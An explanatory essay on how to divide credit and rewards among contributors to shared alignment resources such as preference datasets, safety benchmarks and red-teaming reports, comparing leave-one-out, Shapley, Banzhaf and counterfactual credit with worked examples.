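# Fair credit and reward division in collaborative alignment research and data projects

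## Shared alignment work and the question of who is owed what

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, and of finding out where they don't. Much of that work goes into resources that many researchers share, such as collections of human judgements for training models, tests for comparing models, and files of documented failures. These nearly always have many makers. For example, one organisation designs a collection of judgements, a few thousand hired workers supply them, and volunteers check a sample. When the result brings in money or a publication, its makers have to decide how to divide the money or credit. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how groups can share what they produce together, has dealt with this question since the 1950s. Scientific publishing has its own customs for it, which are older and much vaguer.

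### Three kinds of joint output

Preference data record which of two or more model responses a person judged better, and developers use them to train models towards the kind of answer people choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 such comparisons. A labelling platform hired 3,603 annotators in five countries and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators read four candidate responses to a prompt, picked one, and continued the conversation, writing every prompt after the first themselves. The paper lists fifteen authors, and its acknowledgements name other contributors, including outside advisers who reviewed the plans and staff who set up the data collection.

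A benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of prompts or tasks and a metric for scoring what a model does with them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave this working definition to the five safety-benchmark developers they interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality*. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks. AILuminate, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, is one of the more elaborate. It tests whether chatbots give hazardous answers in 12 categories such as violent crime and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's parts: a written standard for unacceptable answers, 24,000 prompts, an automatic evaluator that combines several language models, a grading scale, and the infrastructure to run it all. Three suppliers provided roughly equal numbers of the prompts. Two companies labelled the responses on which MLCommons trained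 the evaluator, and fifteen volunteers checked samples of the prompts for realism.

Red-teaming is deliberate testing for bad behaviour, and a red-team finding is a documented case of an AI system behaving unsafely in such a test. Testers often submit their findings as "flaw reports". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants searched for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote 200 reports in two days. The organisers paid $7,400 in bounties, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). A start-up supplied the interface most participants used, a bounty platform carried messages between them and the judges,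 and volunteers coached people whose reports fell short. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes then judged the reports, each of which McGregor and colleagues liken to a small peer review.

Much AI red-teaming is now automated, including 190 of the 228 exercises and methods reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). When Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model fixed and changed only its instructions, features such as the length of the instructions and the presence of examples predicted how often attacks succeeded. So the person who wrote the instructions contributed to the findings, even if a program generated every attack.

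### Why nobody can price the parts one at a time

Dividing the proceeds by putting a price on each piece and paying its maker fails when the pieces overlap or depend on each other.

The first problem in dividing rewards is that contributions can overlap. If ten people report the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), their reports identify only one jailbreak. Software security has long had this problem, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) notes that bounty platforms still receive large numbers of duplicate or near-duplicate reports. Datasets can overlap too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes a search for public red-teaming datasets in which the later entries among a hundred included many duplicates of higher-ranked ones. A buyer who paid full price for every contribution would pay repeatedly for the same thing. MLCommons guarded against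 this in its terms for prompt suppliers, which allowed them to submit variants of a new prompt only if the variants were not essentially the same prompt.

But what counts as a repeat depends on who receives it. A second report of a flaw adds little for a company that already knows about it, but it may add a lot for another company whose model has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that the finder usually has to report a flaw to each company separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. The purpose of the work also matters. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten annotators judge each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment because they were studying how far people's preferences differ. A developer who needs only one answer per prompt would see all but one of those judgements as waste.

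Some contributions are not useful on their own. AILuminate's prompts need a standard and an evaluator. The DEF CON reports depended on a published statement of what OLMo was for, because participants could win a bounty only by showing that the model departed from its own documentation. One participant with a background in policy research got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong. The finding counted because the model card, the document that sets out a model's intended uses, was loose enough for a reader to think it covered legal advice. The panel then amended the card. It is hard to say how much credit for that finding belongs to the tester and how much to the people who wrote the model card.

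Credit for labels can be just as hard to divide. One developer told Li and colleagues that the expert annotators for his mental-health benchmark held big group discussions and then annotated in several rounds, because even specialists struggled to agree on what was harmful. No single person makes a label produced this way. More generally, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that the value of a training data point depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance, and the rest of the data. They rightly regard this dependence as reasonable, but it means that data points can't have fixed prices.

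### Contribution, credit, reward and responsibility

Arguments about "credit" for joint work tend to confuse four different things. A contribution is what someone added to the output. Credit is public recognition for it. Reward is what the contributor gets in return, whether money, authorship or access to the finished product. Responsibility is the duty to answer for errors.

People who contribute to a project often don't receive both pay and credit. The Community Alignment annotators supplied every comparison in the dataset and were paid wages, but the fifteen listed authors were other people. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three public red-teaming exercises, the first of which enrolled 457 people. They thank the participants as a group and mention that some participants and partners declined individual credit by choosing to remain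 anonymous.

Responsibility is the easiest of these to forget. While judging reports at DEF CON, the panel discovered that the event's set-up linked OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Somebody has to answer for such a mistake, and a list of who earned which bounty doesn't help identify them. Some projects collect names for this purpose. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with questions from nearly 1,000 experts, required each question to carry its writer's name and affiliation "to maintain accountability and accuracy".

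Authorship is awkward because it gives public recognition and helps a career, and readers also take it as a sign of who stands behind the work. AILuminate lists its main authors first, then further contributors, then the three chairs. The order is random except for the first two names and the last three. A reader can therefore learn roughly what kind of role someone had, but almost nothing about who did more.

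Hourly pay rewards effort, so Community Alignment annotators with the same country and education earned the same rate however much or little their judgements changed a trained model. A bounty rewards results, so a hacker whose report the panel rejects gets nothing for the hours spent on it. Results are often hard to observe, however. The developers who spoke to Li and colleagues were often unsure whether anyone was using their benchmarks.

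A reward can also serve to recruit and retain people, whatever their effort or results so far. On the first day at DEF CON, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, well below the $500 it paid for evidence of a systematic failure. One security engineer, frustrated when the panel turned down his early reports, collected some of the small bounties and later won several larger ones, $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without the early payments and a later tightening of the rules. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' guess about one man. Feffer and colleagues found that other exercises offered inducements ranging from fixed pay and prize money to an appeal to help AI safety. Volunteers who answer such an appeal don't need money to take part. Whether they deserve a share of what the findings later earn is a separate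 question, and a project that recruits them successfully can easily get it wrong.

### Coalitions, values and marginal contributions

The mathematics of division deals mainly with results. It starts with the contributors, called "players" in game theory. A contributor can be a person, a team or a data source, and somebody has to decide how to count them. AILuminate's three prompt suppliers, for example, might count as three contributors, as one, or as all the individuals who wrote prompts for them. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, including one alone, none of them, or all of them together (the grand coalition). The value function assigns each coalition a single number for what it would have produced by itself. A marginal contribution is the rise in value when a contributor joins a given coalition.

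In symbols, let N = {1, …, n} be the set of contributors. A coalition is a subset S ⊆ N, and there are 2ⁿ of them. The value function v assigns a real number v(S) to each, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. If contributor i is not in S, then i's marginal contribution to S is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

These definitions are close to those in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022), which calls v the characteristic function and uses "coalition" only for subsets with at least one member. Counting the empty subset as a coalition is convenient because it is the one the first contributor joins. Much of v is hypothetical, since usually only the grand coalition has worked together and someone must estimate what the smaller groups would have achieved.

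Rozemberczki and colleagues give an example with three players, who would earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when working alone or joining one other player, but only 2 when joining both, so there is no single amount that player 1 adds. Paying each player their stand-alone value would cost 7 + 11 + 14 = 32, which is more than the 25 the group earns. Paying each player what the group would lose if that player left would cost 2 + 4 + 7 = 13, leaving 12 with no rule for who gets it.

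### Ana, Ben and Chen

In a simpler invented case, a benchmark needs a grading protocol and one set of test prompts. Ana supplies the protocol, and Ben and Chen each supply a set of prompts. Either set will do, and having both is no better than having one. The finished benchmark earns $60,000, so v, in thousands of dollars, is 60 for any coalition that contains Ana and at least one of the other two, and 0 for every other coalition.

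| Coalition | What it has | v |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 0 |
| Ana | A protocol, no prompts | 0 |
| Ben | Prompts, no protocol | 0 |
| Chen | Prompts, no protocol | 0 |
| Ana and Ben | A protocol and prompts | 60 |
| Ana and Chen | A protocol and prompts | 60 |
| Ben and Chen | Two sets of prompts, no protocol | 0 |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | A protocol and two sets of prompts | 60 |

Leave-one-out, the rule many people think of first, pays each contributor what would be lost without them, so contributor i receives v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Ghorbani and Zou discuss this rule for data and reject it because it does not meet their conditions for an equitable valuation. In our example, Ben and Chen have no protocol without Ana and earn nothing, so Ana receives 60 − 0 = 60. Ana and Chen still earn 60 without Ben, so Ben receives 60 − 60 = 0. Chen receives 0 for the same reason.

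The three figures happen to add up to the $60,000 available, but the rule gives all of it to Ana, who could have earned nothing on her own. Ben and Chen each get zero only because the other is there. If Chen had never joined, leave-one-out would assign $60,000 each to Ben and Ana, twice the money available. The rule also removes only one person at a time, so it never accounts for the fact that there would be no benchmark without both Ben and Chen. Two better-known approaches use all eight rows of the table: the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined, and the core, which is the set of divisions that pay every coalition at least what it could produce alone.

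## The Shapley value and the case for its fairness

Leave-one-out measures what each contributor adds to an otherwise complete team. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a measure that considers every point at which a contributor could have joined the team. His paper, *A Value for n-Person Games*, asked what a player should expect from playing a game. His 1967 paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, still described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Economists and computer scientists now often treat it as a standard of fair division, which is a further claim that needs its own argument.

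### Averaging over every joining order

Suppose the contributors join a project one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in value at the moment of joining. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Ana, Ben and Chen can join in six orders (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Joining order | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chen adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen | 0 | 60 | 0 |
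| Ana, Chen, Ben | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben, Ana, Chen | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Chen, Ana | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen, Ana, Ben | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen, Ben, Ana | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Ana completes the benchmark in four of the six possible orders, those in which someone with prompts arrives before her. Ben completes it only when the order is Ana, Ben, Chen.

Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, so the usual formula groups the orders by who was already there. For contributor i,

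φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. They can arrive in |S|! orders, and the people after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, out of n! in all. With three contributors the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single person and 1/3 for joining both others. Ana's share is therefore (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 60) + (1/6 × 60) + (1/3 × 60) = 40.

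In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the same formula gives 5⅓, 8⅓ and 11⅓. Unlike the stand-alone values and the leave-one-out payments, these add up to the 25 available.

### Four axioms and one rule

Nobody joins a real benchmark project in random order, so the averaging is not an argument for fairness in itself. The usual argument starts from four conditions, or axioms, on any rule for dividing the total:

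- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the value of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a project's value is the sum of two separate values, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the two, and multiplying every value by a constant multiplies every share by it.

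Shapley himself used three axioms because his first covered both efficiency and the null player, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, is enough for the proof.

The Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. De Clippel and Serrano (2005) call this surprising, since the axioms don't mention averaging.

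The proof starts with a group R and an all-or-nothing project that is worth 1 if every member of R takes part and 0 otherwise. People outside R add nothing, so by the null-player axiom they get nothing. The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 1. Each member must therefore get 1/|R|, so these three axioms alone determine the division for this kind of project.

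Every value function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of all-or-nothing projects, one for each group R, each multiplied by a number c(R) that can be negative. By additivity, contributor i's share must then be the sum of c(R)/|R| over all groups R that include i. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, calls the all-or-nothing projects "primitive games" and credits Shapley with the decomposition.

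The benchmark's income breaks up into 60 for Ana and Ben together, 60 for Ana and Chen together, and −60 for all three, which corrects for counting the income twice. Splitting each amount equally within its group gives Ana 60/2 + 60/2 − 60/3 = 40. Ben and Chen each get 60/2 − 60/3 = 10.

### What each axiom assumes

Anyone who accepts the value function but thinks the 40, 10 and 10 split is unfair has to reject at least one axiom. In the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, Endriss (2025) finds the case for efficiency, symmetry and the null player convincing but expects some disagreement about additivity. For shared research work, symmetry is open to dispute too.

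Suppose Ben spent three months and $6,000 of his own money writing his prompts by hand, while Chen generated an equally useful set in an afternoon. Their marginal contributions are identical, so symmetry requires identical pay, and after expenses Ben keeps $4,000 and Chen $10,000. Subtracting Ben's costs in the value function doesn't help him, because it lowers the value of every coalition he belongs to by $6,000, and his Shapley value falls by the same amount. He would do better if the group refunded expenses first. He would get his $6,000 back, and if the group split the remaining $54,000 in the old proportions, he would receive another $9,000, Ana $36,000, and Chen $9,000. Whether the others owe him a refund probably depends on whether they asked him to spend the money, and the value function doesn't include that information.

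The weighted Shapley value divides each all-or-nothing project in proportion to weights fixed in advance, such as hours worked. This can go badly wrong. If Ben's weight is 2 and the other two have weight 1, Ben still gets $10,000, while Chen's share rises to $15,000 and Ana's drops to $35,000. The extra weight gives Ben more of the project he shares with Ana, but it also assigns him more of the −60 correction, and the two effects cancel.

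Defenders of symmetry can fairly reply that it concerns only results, and that a project can pay for effort or need separately, as Community Alignment did with hourly wages. This means the Shapley value covers only part of what people may be owed.

The null-player axiom is harsher. If Dora joins the project and spends a month on translations that turn out to be unusable, she gets nothing and the others' shares don't change. Honest work that fails is common in red-teaming, where a careful search may well find no flaw. Dropping the axiom allows many other rules. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) list several that are efficient and linear and don't depend on people's names, including equal division and the "solidarity value", which replaces each person's marginal contribution with the average marginal contribution of the coalition's members. Equal division would give all four people $15,000. The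 solidarity value would give Dora about $10,400, Ben and Chen $13,750 each, and Ana about $22,100.

But these rules would pay Dora just as much if she had done no work, and the money would come from the people whose work succeeded. A better remedy is to pay for the attempt, with a wage or a fee agreed beforehand. The group could also define v as what a piece of work could reasonably have been expected to produce when it began, so a well-aimed search that found nothing would no longer count as zero.

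Linearity looks more like a useful convenience than a moral demand. Dividing the total equally among everyone who adds something to at least one coalition satisfies the other three axioms but violates linearity. For the benchmark, this rule pays Ana, Ben and Chen $20,000 each. Suppose Ana also earns $60,000 from a job she does entirely alone. If the group divides the two sums separately, Ana gets $80,000 and the others get $20,000 each. If it pools them first, everyone gets $40,000. The Shapley value gives Ana $100,000 and the others $10,000 each in both cases, so nobody can gain by arguing over whether to pool the sums.

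A commenter in the forum thread *What are some alternatives to Shapley values which drop additivity?* gives a reason to resist linearity. Someone who may end up in either of two projects, one of which would pay them little, might accept less from the better-paid project in return for more from the other. Linearity rules out this kind of insurance. As the commenter suspects, though, the example may show only that an extra dollar matters more to people with less money.

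The proof is also odd in that it applies additivity to imaginary projects, such as the one that loses $60,000 when all three people take part. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for the project in question, the smaller projects that its coalitions could run, and whatever results from adding and subtracting these. This narrows the assumption a good deal, but it still covers the losing project, which is what is left after subtracting the Ana–Ben and Ana–Chen projects from the whole.

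The stronger reply is that the Shapley value can be derived without linearity. Young replaces both linearity and the null-player axiom with "strong monotonicity", which requires that a contributor who adds at least as much to every coalition in one project as in another be paid at least as much in the first. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry. The equal-split rule violates strong monotonicity, because pooling the accounts doubles Ben's pay even though his contributions haven't changed.

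*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) keeps the null player axiom and replaces additivity with two protections against manipulation. A coalition must not be able to raise its members' total reward by shifting worth among its subgroups or by lowering its own worth. These protections matter when the estimates of what each group could have achieved come from the groups themselves.

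These results usefully shift the disagreement to the assumptions behind the Shapley value. Young points out that his proof needs only the assumption that a person's share depends on just their own marginal contributions. People who think results should determine the division will find that natural, but anyone who thinks the group owes Dora a share for trying will not, and no theorem can settle their disagreement.

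The last axiom, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the total. This is hard to object to when dividing $60,000 in the bank, but it is optional when dividing a model's test score.

### Data sources as players

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data. One of their motivating questions was how to compensate 1,000 patients whose medical histories are used to train a model to predict heart disease. In their method, Data Shapley, each player is a data source, which can be a single patient's record or all the data from one hospital. v(S) is a model's score on separate test data after training only on the sources in S. Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require training a new model for every subset of sources, so they estimate them from a random sample of the orders in which the sources could join.

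Ghorbani and Zou state three conditions for an equitable valuation, which correspond to the null player, symmetry and additivity, and argue that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiple, satisfies them. This is wrong, because leave-one-out also satisfies all three. Removing a record that never affects the score leaves the score unchanged, removing either of two interchangeable records changes it by the same amount, and the changes for separate test questions add up. Their stated reason for rejecting leave-one-out therefore fails. The uniqueness theorem also requires efficiency, which leave-one-out violates whenever its payments don't sum to the total.

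Their experiments are better evidence. They mislabelled some examples in three datasets, each used for a different model, and inspected the data starting with the examples each method ranked lowest. Data Shapley found the bad labels soonest in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on one model and about as well as random inspection on the other two.

Using Shapley values to set pay is a problem when a value is negative. Ghorbani and Zou used data from UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, to value 22 health centres by how much their patients' data improved cancer predictions. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Older people in the whole dataset were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age, and Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this unusual pattern made the model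 less accurate. A developer can sensibly leave such data out. But if Shapley values were taken literally as payments, the centre would owe money, which would be absurd because its patients supplied honest records.

### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and other semivalues

If the aim is only to find the worst data, the values don't need to satisfy efficiency, which means adding up to a particular total. Wang and Jia (2022) make this point in *Data Banzhaf*, following Yongchan Kwon and James Zou. Test accuracy seldom represents money, and multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

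Rules that keep the other three axioms are called semivalues. By a theorem that Wang and Jia take from Dubey and colleagues (1981), every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight on a coalition depends only on its size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the coalition of everybody else. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every coalition the same weight:

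βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The Banzhaf value is the average amount contributor i would add if each of the others tossed a fair coin to decide whether to take part. Four coalitions leave Ana out, and she adds 0, 60, 60 and 60 to them, so her Banzhaf value is 180/4 = 45. Ben adds 60 to the coalition containing only Ana and nothing to the other three that leave him out, so his is 60/4 = 15.

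| Rule | Weight on joining nobody | Weight on joining each single person | Weight on joining both others | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| A Beta Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The Banzhaf payments come to $75,000, which is more than the project has. Scaling them down to fit would give Ana $36,000 and the other two $12,000 each. This division is usable, and it is efficient, symmetric and still pays null players nothing. By the uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley value has these three properties and is also linear, so the scaled division must break linearity.

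In exchange, the Banzhaf value offers stability when the scores are noisy. Neural network training is usually partly random, so training twice on the same data gives slightly different scores. Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, where 1 means identical rankings.

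The weights are part of the explanation. With 20 data points, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/20 to the single coalition of all the others, and about 1/1,800,000 to each coalition of nine or ten. An error in one heavily weighted score can therefore upset the whole ranking. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/524,288. Wang and Jia define a rule's "safety margin" as the smallest error in the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly distinguishable data points, and they prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue.

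Beta Shapley, which Kwon and Zou proposed in 2021, is a family of semivalues with adjustable weights. A user can give more weight to small coalitions, where adding a data point makes a visible difference, than to large ones, where its effect is lost in noise. The version in the table slightly favours small coalitions, and its payments fall $10,000 short of the total. Wang and Jia report that the Banzhaf value outperformed both Beta Shapley and the ordinary Shapley value at detecting bad data and at weighting examples during this kind of training. This is good evidence for using the Banzhaf value to clean a dataset, but it has little bearing on three people dividing a cheque, who have an agreed value function without noise and need their shares to add up to the total.

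### Shapley credit and counterfactual credit

Leave-one-out is also used outside machine learning, under the name counterfactual credit. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often measure someone's impact as the value of the world with that person's action minus its value without it. In *Shapley values*, a post that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sempere (2019) collected cases where counterfactual credit gives strange results and argued for using the Shapley value instead.

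With two contributors it is easy to see why counterfactual credits fail to add up. They come to

[v(1,2) − v(2)] + [v(1,2) − v(1)] = v(1,2) + [v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)].

The last bracket is the value the two add by working together. It is positive when they need each other, so their counterfactual credits exceed the total, and negative when they duplicate each other's work, so the credits fall short. In one of Sempere's cases, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as effectively. The counterfactual credits come to $1.6 million for $1.4 million of good, while the Shapley values are $1.1 million for the charity and $300,000 for the foundation. Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, each get no counterfactual credit and a Shapley value of one half.

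The gap also appears when people do harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate and release GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where the first release does all the damage. Judged counterfactually, none of the ten is responsible for any of it. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the responsibility, which is surely closer to what most people would say.

Sempere also wanted people to use Shapley values when deciding what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need one donation each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the big project, each can claim counterfactual credit for 15 units, although they could have produced 20 in total by funding the smaller ones. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing by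 Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued against sharing out credit in this way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, on which people who produce a benefit together each count an equal part of it as their own. Carter quotes two of his cases in *Dilemmas*. In the first, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You can be one of the four, or you can go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person will take your place. On the share-of-the-total view, joining looks better because your share would be 25 lives, but the ten people would then die even though the miners would have been saved without you. In the second case, nobody can replace you, and you could instead save 50 people alone. Leaving now looks better because 50 is more than your share of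 25, but only 50 people would live when 100 could have.

A commenter on Sempere's post raised the same objection to the Shapley value. If Bob has already paid for the big project, Alice should complete it and produce 15 units, yet she would go elsewhere if she compared her 7.5-unit share with the 10 units she could produce there. Another commenter correctly answered that this misuses the method. With Bob's money committed, Alice's leaving produces only 10 units in total, so her Shapley value for leaving is 5. The Shapley value also gives the right answers in Parfit's cases if the value function includes what you could do on your own. Joining scores 26 against 28 for going elsewhere in the first case, and 62.5 against 50 in the second.

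The Shapley formula gives the grand coalition's value a weight of 1/n in each member's share. If the values of all smaller coalitions stay fixed, each member's Shapley value is therefore highest exactly when the total is highest. Used correctly, the Shapley value leads to the same choice as comparing the outcomes directly, but it takes much more work.

The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the direct comparison and argues that the apparent counterexamples disappear once people ask what others would really do. This seems right about Alice and Bob. Counterfactual reasoning leads Alice to the big project only if she expects Bob to choose it whatever she does, and then she should join him. If they can talk first, they can compare 15 with 20 and fund the two small projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* takes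 the opposite side and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. A reader objected that the value won't help anyone choose what to fund, except indirectly, through rewards for past work and judgements of track records. Large funders have to allow for how others will respond to them over the years, but a careful counterfactual estimate would already include those responses.

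The Shapley value has different weaknesses when used to divide credit after the event, including that the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In Sempere's invented vaccination campaign, a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more people. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The 2026 post makes a related objection to equal shares: a donor would get half the credit for paying a person to deliver medicine but all of it for paying a robot to do so.

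*An interactive Shapley value explainer* raises another weakness, which is that the formula ignores how likely each coalition was. If Ana had published her protocol years before anyone thought of writing prompts, only the two orders that begin with her would be realistic. Averaging over those two would give Ben and Chen $30,000 each and Ana nothing. But a rule that followed the real order would reward people for holding back until everyone else had committed. Sempere describes a donor who waits in this way and then claims the entire result. Weighting all orders equally removes the incentive to wait, but it includes some orders that could never have happened.

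A reader of the 2026 post distinguished between sharing a fixed amount of credit and choosing what to do, which matters for most of this dispute. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have finished their parts, and Chen can either write a second set of prompts or spend the time on a separate job worth $5,000. He should take the job, because more prompts would add nothing, even though the Shapley value would assign him $10,000 for writing them. But if he wrote his set at the same time as Ben, when neither could be sure that the other would finish, his counterfactual value of zero is a poor measure of what the group owes him.

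## Choosing what counts as value

Ana, Ben and Chen could easily choose a value function, because their benchmark earned $60,000 and nobody disputed that it would have earned nothing without a protocol. Most alignment work has no price, so someone has to decide what to measure, and the Shapley value then divides whatever that person chose. The four axioms don't help with this choice, because the Shapley value satisfies them for any value function, sensible or not.

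### Scoring coalitions that never existed

Shapley values require a score for every coalition, including some that could never have worked in practice. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, give the example of a data supplier and an auditor who corrects the labels. Suppose the data improve a model by 40 points and the audit adds another 20. The calculation also requires a value for the audit with no data to audit. If that value is zero, the supplier gets 50 points and the auditor 10. If it is 20, they get 40 and 20. Zero is the natural answer, but nothing in the project's records confirms it, and using it gives the supplier half the credit for the auditor's improvement.

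In another of their examples, two contributors supply identical data at successive stages of training. The first set adds 5 units and the second only 1, because the model has already learned most of what the data contain. If the second set would also have added 5 to the untrained model, the Shapley value gives each contributor 3.

Zheng and colleagues propose averaging only over the joining orders that the production process allowed. That gives 40 and 20 in the first example and 5 and 1 in the second, and nobody has to invent a score. But whoever comes first in a chain of necessary steps can end up with nothing, as with Ana's early protocol.

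### Preference data

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) suggest two value functions for preference data in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. Both evaluate a model trained on the coalition's comparisons. The first is the average score the trained model's answers receive from a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. The second is the trained model's accuracy on comparisons held out of training, meaning how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. In either case, the empty coalition stands for the untrained base model, so the sources share only the improvement over it.

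Measuring value by held-out accuracy credits a data source for teaching a model to agree with the labels on the held-out pairs, including the wrong ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels. One high-scoring reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. If a data source had taught the model to do this, the source would have received credit for it under held-out accuracy.

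Accuracy also only loosely predicts results when developers use the comparisons to build a reward model and then train a chatbot with it. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of about the same quality. A contributor whose data raised the score from 50 to 68 might therefore have made no difference to the chatbot. Using a reward model's score as the value function removes the need for held-out labels but introduces that model's biases. Land and Bikel found that reward models were relatively better at judging style than at judging facts.

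The choice of goals can matter more than the choice of measure. Suppose one source supplies comparisons about helpfulness and another about safety, and the developer tests for both qualities:

| Improvement over the base model | Helpfulness test | Harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness source alone | 12 | −2 |
| Safety source alone | 0 | 12 |
| Both sources | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value, helpfulness source | 11 | −2 |
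| Shapley value, safety source | −1 | 12 |

Shapley values are linear, so when the two tests are combined in a weighted average, each source's value is the same weighted average of its values in the table. With equal weights, the helpfulness source gets 4.5 and the safety source 5.5. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, they get 7.1 and 2.9. The total is 10 in every case, so changing the weights only moves money from one source to the other.

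### Benchmark questions

Benchmarks exist largely to tell models apart, and item response theory, a branch of educational testing, measures how much each question helps. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance that a model answers correctly (or safely, on a safety benchmark) is

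P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

and the information the question gives about that model is

I = a²P(1 − P).

With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when P = 0.5, but only about 0.05 when P = 0.05 or 0.95. A question that a model nearly always fails therefore provides as little information about the model as one it nearly always passes. The formula squares the discrimination a, so, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, doubling a quadruples the information at a given P.

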